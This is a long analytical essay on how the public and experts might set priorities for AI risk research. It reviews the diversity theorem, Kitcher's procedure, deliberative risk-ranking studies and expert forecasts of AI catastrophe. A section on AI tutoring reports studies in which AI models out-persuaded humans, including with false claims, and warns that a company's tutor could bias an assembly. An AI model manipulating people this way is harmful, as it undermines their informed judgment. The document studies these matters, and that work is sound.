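Hong and Page imagine a finite set of solutions to a problem, each with a value, and one of them better than all the rest. A solver starts from one solution, moves to a better one if they can see it, and eventually gets stuck. In a group, another member then continues from that point, and the group stops only when nobody can see an improvement. The theorem has these conditions:

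- All solvers use the same values and never move to a worse solution.
- No solver can reach the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever a group might get stuck short of the best solution, some kind of solver in the pool can see a way forward.
- One kind of solver has the highest average score when working alone.
- Selection is random, every kind of solver has some chance of selection, and the same kind can come up many times.

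Hong and Page proved that, under certain assumptions, a large enough group drawn at random from a much larger pool will do better than an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. The proof also needs a rule against ties, since otherwise two solvers could keep moving the group back and forth between equally good solutions.

For example, suppose four research budgets are worth 20, 50, 70 and 100 points. Ana can get from 20 or 50 to 100, but gets stuck at 70. Ben gets stuck at 20 and 50, but can get from 70 to 100. If they start from each budget equally often, Ana averages 92.5 points alone and Ben 67.5. Two people who think exactly like Ana still average 92.5, while Ana and Ben together always reach 100.

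The theorem is less impressive than it sounds, because in a large enough pool the top scorers are all copies of the best solver, while a large random group contains every kind of solver. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has little mathematical content and doesn't justify conclusions about real people. Hong and Page also ran simulations in which the best solvers were not all identical, and random groups of ten still did slightly better than groups of the best. But Grim, Singer and colleagues found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019) that this result depended on how randomly the values of solutions were arranged. When nearby solutions had similar values, so that skill on one problem was useful on the next, groups of the best solvers could do better.

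The political theorist Hélène Landemore used the theorem in *Democratic Reason* (2013) to argue that including more people tends to make political decisions wiser. More people bring more ways of seeing a problem, and nobody knows in advance which of them a new problem will need. When a group has to stay small enough to talk, Landemore therefore favours choosing its members by lot. Jason Brennan objects in *Against Democracy* (2016) that the theorem assumes participants are capable, and that many voters are not. The theorem also doesn't show that a random group would beat a diverse group of experts.

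Some of the theorem's conditions don't hold at all when people choose among AI risks. People don't share one scale of value for harms as different as chatbot dependence and loss of control, and they can't reliably recognise an improvement. If a funder moved $10 million from tests of deception to research on jobs, decades might pass before anyone knew whether the change had helped. A persuasive speaker could easily lead the group to a worse budget, which the theorem assumes cannot happen.

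The condition that somebody can always see a way forward is more plausible, at least in part. Reddit users' early posts about dependence on ChatGPT are a good reason to include people with different experience when listing and describing risks, but they are not evidence that a random group would estimate the chance of losing control of AI better than specialists would.

### Foreigners and future people

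Whatever method a country uses, it has to decide whose views count. Kitcher's work suggests four possible answers. The citizens of the country that pays for the research could decide considering only their own interests. They could decide after learning what outsiders need. Everyone alive could take part, or everyone alive and people not yet born. In 2001, Kitcher preferred the second answer, because citizens of one democracy share at least some democratic ideals.

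Mastroleo (2011), in *La evaluación de la investigación científica en las sociedades democráticas*, objects that this national framework doesn't suit international medical research, which often raises ethical problems in developing countries. Kitcher dropped the framework in his 2011 version, and in 2013 he described his ideal as "internationalist and cosmopolitan". He asks why nationality should decide who is represented, when nobody would allocate seats by how much tax people pay. He also doubts that anyone in a forum that included people from poor countries could defend neglecting those countries' urgent needs.

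AI is a hard test for the 2001 answer. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, while people almost everywhere will live with the effects. Suppose American citizens divide an American budget after hearing from people in other countries. They would probably serve outsiders quite well on loss of control, because a system that nobody could stop would threaten Americans too. The interests of Americans and outsiders diverge more on jobs. Americans might hear about the call-centre workers in Manila and still prefer to study the effects on offices in Ohio. They might also give little money to testing whether safeguards work in languages that few Americans speak.

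Medical research shows how far a research agenda can drift from the needs of people who neither pay for the research nor decide on it. Reiss and Kitcher report that only 13 of 1,393 new drugs approved between 1975 and 1997 were for tropical infectious diseases. Companies and governments made those choices, so we can't infer from these figures what well-informed citizens of rich countries would have done.

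Giving everyone alive a say would be fairer, though Kitcher's original worry still has some force. Many governments don't represent their own people, and a forum of states might trade away research that embarrassed its most powerful members. A group chosen by lot from many countries would avoid some of this, but nobody would have to obey it. A reasonable compromise is for a country to decide how much of its own money to spend on AI safety research, while people elsewhere help decide how to divide it. Some taxpayers would object to giving foreigners this power, but the objection is weaker when their own country's companies are creating the risks.

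Future people are harder to include. If seats were allocated by population, future people would control every decision. On the low estimate of future births that Cremer and Kemp cite, everyone alive today would together have less than one vote in a million. Kitcher now wants the deliberation to represent points of view, which avoids this result but doesn't show how much weight a future point of view should have.

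Extinction complicates the problem because Kitcher judges a possible future by the lives of the people who actually exist in it, including the descendants we expect to have. If everyone died in 2050, no one would exist in 2200 to complain. Someone who thinks losing all those possible lives would be a tragedy has to bring that belief to the deliberation, where others may reject it. An assembly could appoint advocates for people in 2200, but the advocates would have to guess what those people would want, and those people could never correct them.

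## What briefing and discussion do to lay judgments of risk

The first step of Kitcher's procedure assumes that learning changes what people want from research, but in 2001 he had no good evidence that it does. The closest experiments concern hazards such as earthquakes and food poisoning. Researchers give people written briefings on several hazards, ask them to rank the hazards, let them discuss the ranking, and ask them to rank again. These experiments show whether a few hours of learning and discussion change people's judgments, though they don't quite match Kitcher's first step, because a briefing on earthquakes doesn't explain what seismologists might discover.

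### What the EPA found when it ranked its own problems

Researchers developed these exercises partly because of an awkward finding at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency's head, Lee Thomas, wanted to know which environmental problems posed the greatest risks under existing controls. A task force of about 75 EPA managers and experts compared 31 problems. It produced separate rough rankings for cancer, other health effects, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials, and didn't try to combine the four. Its report, *Unfinished Business*, came out in February 1987.

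Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared its rankings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986 in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). The two often disagreed:

| Problem | EPA experts | Public, among 15 problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical waste | Medium to low | 1st |
| Accidents at chemical plants | Medium to low | 3rd |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10th |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11th |
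| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare | 15th |

The EPA's actual priorities, and the powers Congress had given it, followed the polls more closely than they followed the agency's own experts.

Allen thought the public simply had less information. That is a good explanation for the public's low ranking of global warming, whose consequences lay far in the future and outside ordinary experience. Allen expected people to rank it much higher once they knew more. It is a weaker explanation for their concern about chemical waste. In the polls, 76% of people called its disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health. They seem to have known that most people weren't in danger and to have objected anyway. The experts had also deliberately ignored things the public cares about, such as whether people choose a risk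 or can control it.

The EPA later asked outsiders to check the work, and a committee of its Science Advisory Board produced *Reducing Risk* (1990). The committee's 39 members came from universities, state governments, industry and public interest groups. They were again experts and professionals, so it remained unclear how ordinary people would rank the problems with the same information.

### Which differences are mistakes

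*Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, is the best-known account of why lay people and experts disagree about risk. In one of the experiments behind it, 40 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, and 15 professional risk assessors rated the riskiness of 30 activities and technologies. The League members ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while the experts ranked them 20th and seventh. Yet the League members estimated that nuclear power caused fewer deaths in an average year than anything else on the list.

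Slovic found that lay ratings of risk depended heavily on two groups of qualities. The first, which he called dread, describes hazards that people can't control, that might kill many at once, and that fall on people who never agreed to them. The second describes hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects, or poorly understood by scientists. The experts' ratings mostly followed expected deaths per year.

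Some of the disagreement comes from factual error. People overestimate how often tornadoes kill and underestimate how often diabetes does, because dramatic deaths get more publicity and come to mind more easily. But someone who thinks a danger is worse when a company imposes it on its neighbours has made no factual mistake, and neither has someone who would pay more to prevent one disaster with a thousand victims than a thousand accidents with one victim each. Fear of the unknown is harder to classify. It is reasonable to worry more about a hazard that scientists know little about, because the true toll could be far above their best estimate, but newness alone is not a good reason for concern.

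Friedman (2014), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, argues that values explain most of the gap between Americans' priorities and the size of the dangers. He surveyed about 3,000 people about 100 risks and found that their judgments of which risks killed more people correlated well with the statistics (0.82). Their priorities depended more on which victims they thought deserved protection and which risks they considered the government's responsibility.

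Briefing lay people should help show whether they disagree with experts about facts or about values. The gap between their judgments and the experts' should shrink if they had the facts wrong, and remain if their values differ. But it could also remain because they don't believe the people who wrote the briefing, so a remaining gap doesn't prove that their values differ.

### How deliberative risk ranking works

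Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the most thoroughly tested procedure. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, complained that earlier exercises had described risks inconsistently, and that nobody had checked whether a second group would produce the same ranking. Their method, in the fuller form that later researchers used, runs like this:

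1. Experts choose the hazards. Most studies have used between 6 and 14, because people get confused by more.
2. The experts fix the attributes that will describe every hazard, such as deaths in an average year, deaths in the worst single event, and how well scientists understand it.
3. They write a summary sheet for each hazard, about four pages long and always in the same format. It gives the hazard's score on each attribute and explains how it causes harm, who is exposed, and what people are already doing about it.
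4. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone.
5. Each participant ranks the attributes by importance. From this the organisers calculate a second ranking of the hazards, and the participant looks at where the two differ and revises.
6. The group discusses the hazards and agrees on a joint ranking.
7. Each participant ranks the hazards once more in private, and may reject the group's view.

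The calculation in step 5 resembles the one that Kitcher's arbitrator performs:

concern about a hazard = the sum, over all attributes, of (weight of the attribute × how badly the hazard scores on it)

Suppose a participant ranks nuclear terrorism above pandemic flu, but gives the most weight to deaths in an average year, of which flu causes more. A ranking calculated from those weights may then put flu first. The participant can move flu up, or may realise that they care most about the worst single event. Either way, they have to think about the reasons for their ranking, which an ordinary poll doesn't require.

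### What the experiments found

Florig and colleagues tried the method on 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, then tested it with 218 professional risk managers, so the largest of these experiments provides little evidence about the general public. In 2004, Henry Willis and colleagues had 23 lay people rank ten environmental hazards. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) reports a test in China, in which five groups of eight or nine people also ranked ten environmental hazards. The team had wondered whether Chinese participants would defer more to experts or be more sceptical of public involvement, but found no cultural difference large enough to affect how well the method worked.

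Another team applied the method to homeland security. In autumn 2012, 26 Americans in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica each earned $100 for spending five or six hours ranking ten hazards, including hurricanes and anthrax attacks. The team had reviewed more than 400 reports to describe the hazards by 17 attributes.

In all four experiments, participants' rankings became more alike. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of participants, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

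| Participants | Hazards | First ranking | Final ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 218 risk managers | School health and safety | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 23 lay people, United States | Environmental | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Five groups, China | Environmental | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| 26 lay people in three groups, United States | Homeland security | 0.15 to 0.44 | 0.54 to 0.77 |

In one of the three homeland security groups, the rise was small enough to be chance.

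Participants in these studies were generally satisfied with the process. The calculated rankings matched people's own rankings fairly well, which suggests that participants were applying some stable idea of what makes a risk bad. Morgan and colleagues noticed that risk managers produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which attributes mattered most. This can happen when the same hazards score badly on nearly every attribute. Consistency and agreement were lower for one set of risks that Morgan and colleagues called high-variance.

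The homeland security participants ended up most concerned about pandemic flu, hurricanes and earthquakes, and least concerned about anthrax and cyberattacks. An account based on dread would have predicted a different result, since terrorism scores high on dread. Their final ranking correlated at 0.83 with a ranking by expected deaths. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second workshops, but the later groups weren't significantly more worried about hurricanes. With 26 people, however, the team could have missed a real effect.

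The best direct evidence that the method improves on a poll is *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019), which compared a deliberative ranking of homeland security risks with a nationally representative survey. It reports that the deliberative rankings were better informed and showed fewer signs of bias. But the study did not randomly assign people to a workshop or the survey, so those who gave up most of a day to rank risks may already have differed from the national sample.

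### When briefing changed very little

A Swiss study suggests the opposite. In *Risk Prioritization in the Food Domain Using Deliberative and Survey Methods*, Siegrist, Hübner and Hartmann (2018) asked lay people and experts to prioritise 28 hazards from food and everyday items. According to their conference abstract, *Food Risk Prioritization*, 92 lay people and 14 experts received detailed descriptions of the hazards, ranked them, met in groups of about 15 to discuss the group's average ranking, and then ranked them again. Another 118 lay people answered a survey without receiving any information.

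The discussion made little difference, since the rankings before and after it were highly correlated. The rankings of lay people who had read the descriptions were also highly correlated with those of lay people who hadn't. The briefed lay people still differed significantly from the experts on 18 of the 28 hazards. They were more worried about pesticides and about genetically modified food and animal feed. The experts were more worried about bacteria, food allergens, banned substances in tattoo ink, and cosmetic ingredients that can trigger allergies.

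The descriptions did not reduce the disagreement, which suggests that lack of information did not cause it. Siegrist and colleagues found that trust and confidence were important predictors of how lay people ranked the hazards. Someone who distrusts the food industry or its regulators may remain just as worried after reading that pesticide residues are well below the legal limit. Siegrist and colleagues suspect that the experts relied more on probability and severity and less on mental shortcuts. They still recommend that agencies consider lay rankings alongside risk assessments, partly because the public may then accept the resulting policy more readily.

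A smaller Canadian study, *Risk Ranking* (Webster, Jardine and colleagues, 2008), is consistent with this. In it, 29 lay people and 21 experts read summary sheets on six food hazards and then ranked them, using a shorter version of the Carnegie Mellon method. The two groups differed significantly on five of the hazards. The widest gap was over acrylamide, a chemical that forms when people fry or bake starchy foods, and whose effect on human health was uncertain. Ten of the lay people ranked it first, but none of the experts did. One lay participant said there was "nothing scarier than the unknown". The experts also knew little about acrylamide, but were more willing to wait for evidence.

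### How both results can be true

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. The American and Chinese studies measured how closely participants agreed with one another. Siegrist and colleagues compared lay people's rankings with those of unbriefed people and of experts. If three people rank a hazard second, fifth and eighth, and all rank it fifth after talking, they agree much more closely but their average ranking is the same. A group can also converge on a ranking that experts reject.

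A high correlation can also hide changes that would matter to a funder. Suppose briefing moved one of the 28 food hazards from twentieth place to first and left the others in the same order. The correlation between the old and new rankings would still be about 0.90. So the Swiss result rules out a general reshuffle, but not a large change in how people see one or two risks.

The Swiss study and the 2019 comparison both compared briefed people with unbriefed ones, and their results still conflict. The subject probably explains part of the difference. Most people have bought and eaten food for decades and have opinions about pesticides, while the homeland security participants reported little prior knowledge of the hazards and said they learned most from the workshop. The procedure may matter too. The homeland security workshops had people compare their ranking with one calculated from their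 own priorities. As far as the published descriptions show, the Swiss groups discussed their average ranking without that step. If this is right, tutoring will change judgments most when the subject is unfamiliar and when people have to work with the information instead of just receiving it. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by varying the subject and the procedure separately.

The Swiss result is close to what Kitcher feared from quick attempts to inform people. An assembly on AI risks would therefore need a comparison group that received no briefing. Without one, its organisers might spend a large sum on findings they could have got from a poll.

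### Why agreement isn't accuracy

Even where the method did change rankings, the main tests of its quality were whether participants were consistent, agreed with one another, and were satisfied. Participants can pass all three tests and still be wrong. If a summary sheet overstated the deaths from oil spills tenfold, careful participants would probably rank oil spills higher, agree with one another more, and be satisfied with their work.

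Some of the agreement could also be conformity. In the homeland security study, the group's ranking predicted a participant's final private ranking better (coefficient 0.66) than the participant's own first ranking did (0.36). In the 2004 study, the coefficients were 0.84 and 0.17. The researchers point out that participants reported learning a great deal and felt free to disagree, and that later rankings matched the consequences on the sheets at least as closely as earlier ones did. This is reasonable evidence that participants learned what was on the sheets, but it doesn't show that the sheets were accurate.

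Organisers can check people's beliefs about yearly deaths against records, at least for hurricanes, but they can't check the judgment that a thousand deaths in one day are worse than a thousand spread over a year. When briefed lay people differ from experts on a question of this second kind, the experts' ranking doesn't show that the lay people are wrong.

### Risks with no casualty record

A briefing sheet on hurricanes can draw on a long record of storms. A sheet on discrimination by hiring systems would have audits and court cases, though probably no reliable national total. Loss of control is a technically obscure risk, meaning nobody can judge its likelihood or mechanism from ordinary experience. A sheet on it would have to rely on test results, a few incidents and experts' estimates.

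The closest comparison to loss of control of AI in these experiments is a nuclear detonation by terrorists, which has never happened. The three homeland security groups ranked it first, third and sixth out of ten, and individual rankings were spread almost evenly from top to bottom. Participants disagreed mainly about how likely it was. Some argued that only a government at war had ever used nuclear weapons, while others thought that weapons always spread in the end. The sheet couldn't settle this because its estimates covered a wider range for nuclear terrorism than for any other hazard. After six hours of study and discussion, participants had good arguments on both sides and no way to choose between them, as specialists often do on loss of control.

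It is also hard to predict whether lay people would ignore the risk of losing control of AI or panic about it. Acrylamide alarmed many lay people because scientists knew so little about it. Global warming came last in the polls of the 1980s even though scientists were already worried. Loss of control resembles both. It sounds like something to dread, but it is also abstract and has no identifiable victims, so this evidence doesn't support a confident prediction either way.

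The exercise would probably work better for questions of value, such as whether participants care more about the worst case or about harm that happens every year, and whether it matters that the victims had no choice. For AI, the answers might affect the ranking more than they did for school risks, because discrimination would score badly on present harm and fairness, while loss of control would score badly on the worst case. A separate problem is how to combine such judgments with experts' probabilities, especially when the experts disagree.

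The method would also need two changes before anyone could use it to set a research agenda. First, it ranks risks by how concerned people are, not by what they want studied. The sheets describe existing precautions, so someone would have to add what another $10 million of research might achieve. Second, the sheets would need frequent updates. In 2012, participants ranked cyberattacks last using a sheet that few people would write the same way today, because its evidence dates from long before AI models could hack.

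### Who writes the briefing

Lay people enter this process only at the fourth step. By then, experts have decided which hazards to include, which of their features matter, and what to write about them on the sheets. The homeland security team picked ten hazards, although one published list contained 47 and another 300 categories of threat. The team deliberately chose a varied set, but participants who were most worried about something else could not rank it.

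How organisers divide up the risks also matters. According to Webster and colleagues, the EPA's categories caused confusion because some named the source of the harm and others named where it ended up, such as air or water. The usual list of AI risks has a similar flaw, because it defines misuse by who causes the harm and job loss by what happens to the victim. If a criminal uses a chatbot to exploit a lonely person's attachment to it, organisers could count this as misuse or as mental harm, and whichever category they chose would look larger as a result.

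The choice of which attributes to list can affect judgments even more. A hazard that kills 1,000 people every year looks the same as one with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million if the sheet gives only average deaths per year. If it gives only deaths in the worst year, the second hazard looks a thousand times worse. The homeland security team gave participants both figures to avoid making this choice for them. An organiser who left one out could bias the result even if every number on the sheet were accurate.

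Webster and colleagues concluded that the framing of the attributes seemed to influence participants' choices more than anything else. One lay participant ranked acrylamide high because hardly anybody avoids all the foods listed on its sheet. That inference is sensible, but a list of foods doesn't show how much acrylamide each contains or whether that amount is harmful. Another participant had lost three relatives to BSE ("mad cow disease") and thought about the disease in that light. An information sheet is unlikely to outweigh such an experience, and probably shouldn't be designed to.

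For AI risks, the people best qualified to write the sheets often work for AI companies, or for organisations that depend on the funders whose agenda is under review. Excluding them would make the sheets worse. A better precaution is to have people who disagree write the sheets together, print both versions where they can't agree, and let participants add hazards and attributes before ranking anything. The organisers could also give two randomly chosen groups sheets by rival teams. Any difference between the groups' rankings would show how much the writers had influenced the result.

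### If an AI did the tutoring

An AI system that teaches participants can also persuade them, and current systems are extremely good at persuasion. Organisers may still be tempted to use one because it could answer every participant's questions at once, in any language, for a tiny fraction of what an expert's time costs.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their ratings by about 13 points on average, while elite debaters, four of whom were world champions, moved them by about 8. Eight more hours of paid practice with the AI that had beaten them did not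 significantly improve the debaters' results. In a separate experiment on real donations to charity, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gave. It wrote nearly 300 words per message and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Accuracy hardly mattered. People could barely tell when a persuader was making more false claims, and false claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

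This last result casts doubt on judging a briefing by asking participants whether they learned from it, as was done in the risk-ranking studies. The problem is especially worrying for technically obscure risks, because participants can't check the claims against their own experience. AI's lead over human persuaders was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

Unlike these models, which were told to persuade, a tutor would be told to inform. That difference matters, but whoever runs the system still chooses the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could influence debates by deciding what their models will and won't argue for. An AI company whose model taught an assembly about AI risks would have an obvious interest in the outcome. It might bias the tutor unintentionally, for example by training it to reassure anxious users.

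An AI can also help people think without arguing for anything. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants reflected on a policy with an AI before a group discussion, while others got static material or were in a control group. From start to finish, their opinions moved by an average of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points respectively. These shifts are practically the same, so the AI didn't steer people, at least in total. But if the aim is to change uninformed opinions, a tutor that moves people no more than a control condition may not be very useful.

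AI could also mediate the discussion. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. Participants write down their opinions, and the system drafts many possible group statements. It predicts how each person would rank them, treats those rankings as votes to pick a winner, and revises the winner in response to participants' criticisms. People preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided. The system could help a group write a shared list of what it wants, but it wouldn't check whether the group's beliefs about AI were true. Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that people may not see a mediator as legitimate if nobody can follow how it works.

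Some precautions look easy to take. In the experiments in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short general warning before a conversation helped protect people from an AI that was trying to change their minds. Organisers could also hold the tutor to short messages, have specialists on different sides check its answers, and publish its instructions.

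Organisers could also wait before taking the final vote. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An assembly that votes on the same weekend as its briefing would get the full effect. If the organisers asked for another ranking six months later and the priorities had drifted back, they would have reason to doubt the first ranking, whether an AI or a panel of professors had given the briefing.

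## Public values, expert probabilities, and what to do when experts disagree

A day of briefing and discussion may help people decide whether losing control of AI would be worse than widespread dependence on chatbots, but it won't make them good judges of how likely either is, or of how much research would help. An obvious solution is to split the work, as Kitcher's arbitrator does. The public gives each outcome a weight, and experts estimate the chance that research will bring it about.

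Some evidence supports leaving the estimates to specialists. In 2022, a forecasting tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) about threats to humanity. The first 38 questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the predictions. Educated members of the public would have placed at about the third percentile of the tournament. But relying on specialists also requires them to agree with one another, and they disagree about loss of control.

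### When a dispute between experts changes the budget

Suppose an assembly can fund two of three lines of research that cost the same. It gives a weight of 50 to avoiding loss of control, 30 to preventing misuse, and 20 to reducing everyday harms such as discrimination and chatbot dependence. Two groups of experts then estimate each line's chance of success, and they disagree only about loss of control. The numbers are invented.

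| Research line | Weight | Chance, group A | Chance, group B | Weight × chance, A | Weight × chance, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss of control | 50 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1 | 10 |
| Misuse | 30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3 | 3 |
| Everyday harms | 20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 8 | 8 |

Everyday harms get half the budget whichever group is right. The other half goes to misuse if the assembly believes group A, and to loss of control if it believes group B, even though the public has already said exactly what it cares about.

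With weights of 80, 10 and 10, group A's estimates give scores of 1.6, 1 and 4, and group B's give 16, 1 and 4. Loss of control and everyday harms have the two highest scores in both sets, so the dispute no longer affects which two areas of research are favoured.

A simple rule shows when the dispute matters. On group A's estimates, loss of control beats misuse if 0.02 times its weight is more than 0.10 times the weight of misuse, which means that its weight has to be more than 5 times as large. On group B's estimates, 0.20 replaces 0.02, and its weight only has to be more than half as large. So the experts' dispute decides between the two lines only when the ratio of their weights lies between 0.5 and 5. Below 0.5, both groups' figures favour misuse, and above 5, both favour loss of control. The ratio was about 1.7 with the first set of weights and 8 with the second. (Everyday harms keep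 their place throughout, as long as misuse has less than four times their weight.)

An assembly could therefore settle its weights first and then check whether its decision depends on which experts are right. The top of the range is ten times the bottom because the groups' estimates differ by a factor of ten. If they differed by a factor of 100, the top would be 100 times the bottom, and far fewer assemblies could decide without resolving the dispute.

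The calculation also works only if the weights reflect how much worse people think one harm is than another. Someone dividing 100 points may give loss of control 50 and everyday harms 20 just to show which matters more, without believing that loss of control is exactly two and a half times as bad. Organisers would do better to describe the size of each harm and ask people how many times worse one is than another.

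### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half of the total variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

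| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Some prominent people give much higher figures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the experts' overall estimate of 2% by 2050 with a 25% estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists estimates of 50% from Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and from Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots.

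Part of this spread comes from people answering different questions. The institute describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, but in an earlier interview Amodei gave 10–25% for anything going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which people could survive. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and their panel put the chance of one from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% by late 2030. The institute's definition required about 800 million deaths, and its experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.3%.

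Experts disagree even when they answer the same question. After three rounds of reading one another's reasons, the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study still differed sharply on the probability of the worst outcomes. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 who answered one question about extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Some very high answers raised the mean. An assembly that asked for "the experts' estimate" would therefore get a risk about three times as large if it were given the mean instead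 of the median.

Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the date for every *occupation* at 2116. Nobody knows which biases dominate in such surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field, while Saeri and colleagues suspect that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are unusually worried.

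### What eight weeks of argument achieved

If experts disagree because they haven't heard the best opposing arguments, a long and careful debate should reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes such a debate, held in April and May 2023. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The worried participants were all specialists, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

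The worried group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the disagreement. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. The participants looked for questions that would test their views, but one of the best they found, which will be answered in 2030, was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

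The two sides were much closer about the very long run. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would have a severe effect on humanity within a thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in wellbeing. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. Part of the dispute over research budgets is therefore about timing, since a sceptic could agree that control of AI deserves study but see no reason to hurry.

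Exercises like this often have modest results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed from various such collaborations reported some change in anyone's beliefs, 24% reported none, and most of the others said it was complicated. A debate about AI risk might go differently now, because the sceptics of 2023 said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theory. But an assembly shouldn't expect its experts to resolve their disagreement over a weekend.

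### A high risk and promising research

The estimates in these surveys are probabilities of harm, while the invented example used chances that research would succeed, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk of losing control at 50% but thinks the problem is so hard that a research programme would remove only a five-hundredth of that risk. An optimist puts the risk at 2% and thinks the programme would remove a twentieth of it. Both expect the programme to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, so they should value it equally.

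If instead the experts agree on what share of the risk research would remove, their dispute about the risk becomes a dispute about the budget. Suppose a programme would remove a tenth of the risk of an AI catastrophe, whatever that risk is. That is a cut of 2 percentage points on the worried group's final estimate of 20%, but only 0.012 points on the sceptics' 0.12%. If a misuse programme at the same price would cut the risk of a major attack by 1 point, the two estimates favour different programmes whenever the catastrophe has between half and about 83 times the weight of the attack. Most people's weights would probably fall in that range, though someone who counts all the people who might live in the future could easily give the catastrophe more weight.

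Saeri and colleagues came closest to asking how tractable each risk was when they asked experts to imagine that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell from about 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 18% to 11% for concentration of power. These differences can't serve as estimates of what research would achieve, because the efforts could include laws and the use of known safeguards, and each expert could imagine a different set of efforts. Higher risks can also fall by more percentage points. For a research agenda, the assembly's experts would need to answer the narrower question that O'Brien and colleagues asked about $10 million over two years.

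### Kitcher's rule for divided experts

When experts disagree, Kitcher's arbitrator records every group's estimates. In the chapter after *Organizing Inquiry*, the arbitrator then picks the agenda that best fits the majority view among the people most often considered experts. The invented example shows how this rule can affect a budget.

Suppose 60% of the deliberators regard group A as the experts and 40% choose group B. On the simplest reading of the rule, the arbitrator follows group A and funds misuse. If a few deliberators changed sides, the money would move to loss of control, although the evidence had hardly changed. The rule also doesn't account for how much value a mistake would lose. Choosing misuse loses 7 points if group B is right (3 instead of 10), while choosing loss of control loses only 2 if group A is right (1 instead of 3).

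The arbitrator could instead average the two estimates, weighting each by its group's support. The chance of success for research on loss of control would then be 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.092. Multiplied by its weight of 50, this gives 4.6, which is higher than the 3 for misuse. Loss of control would score higher than misuse whenever group B had more than two-ninths of the support, about 22%.

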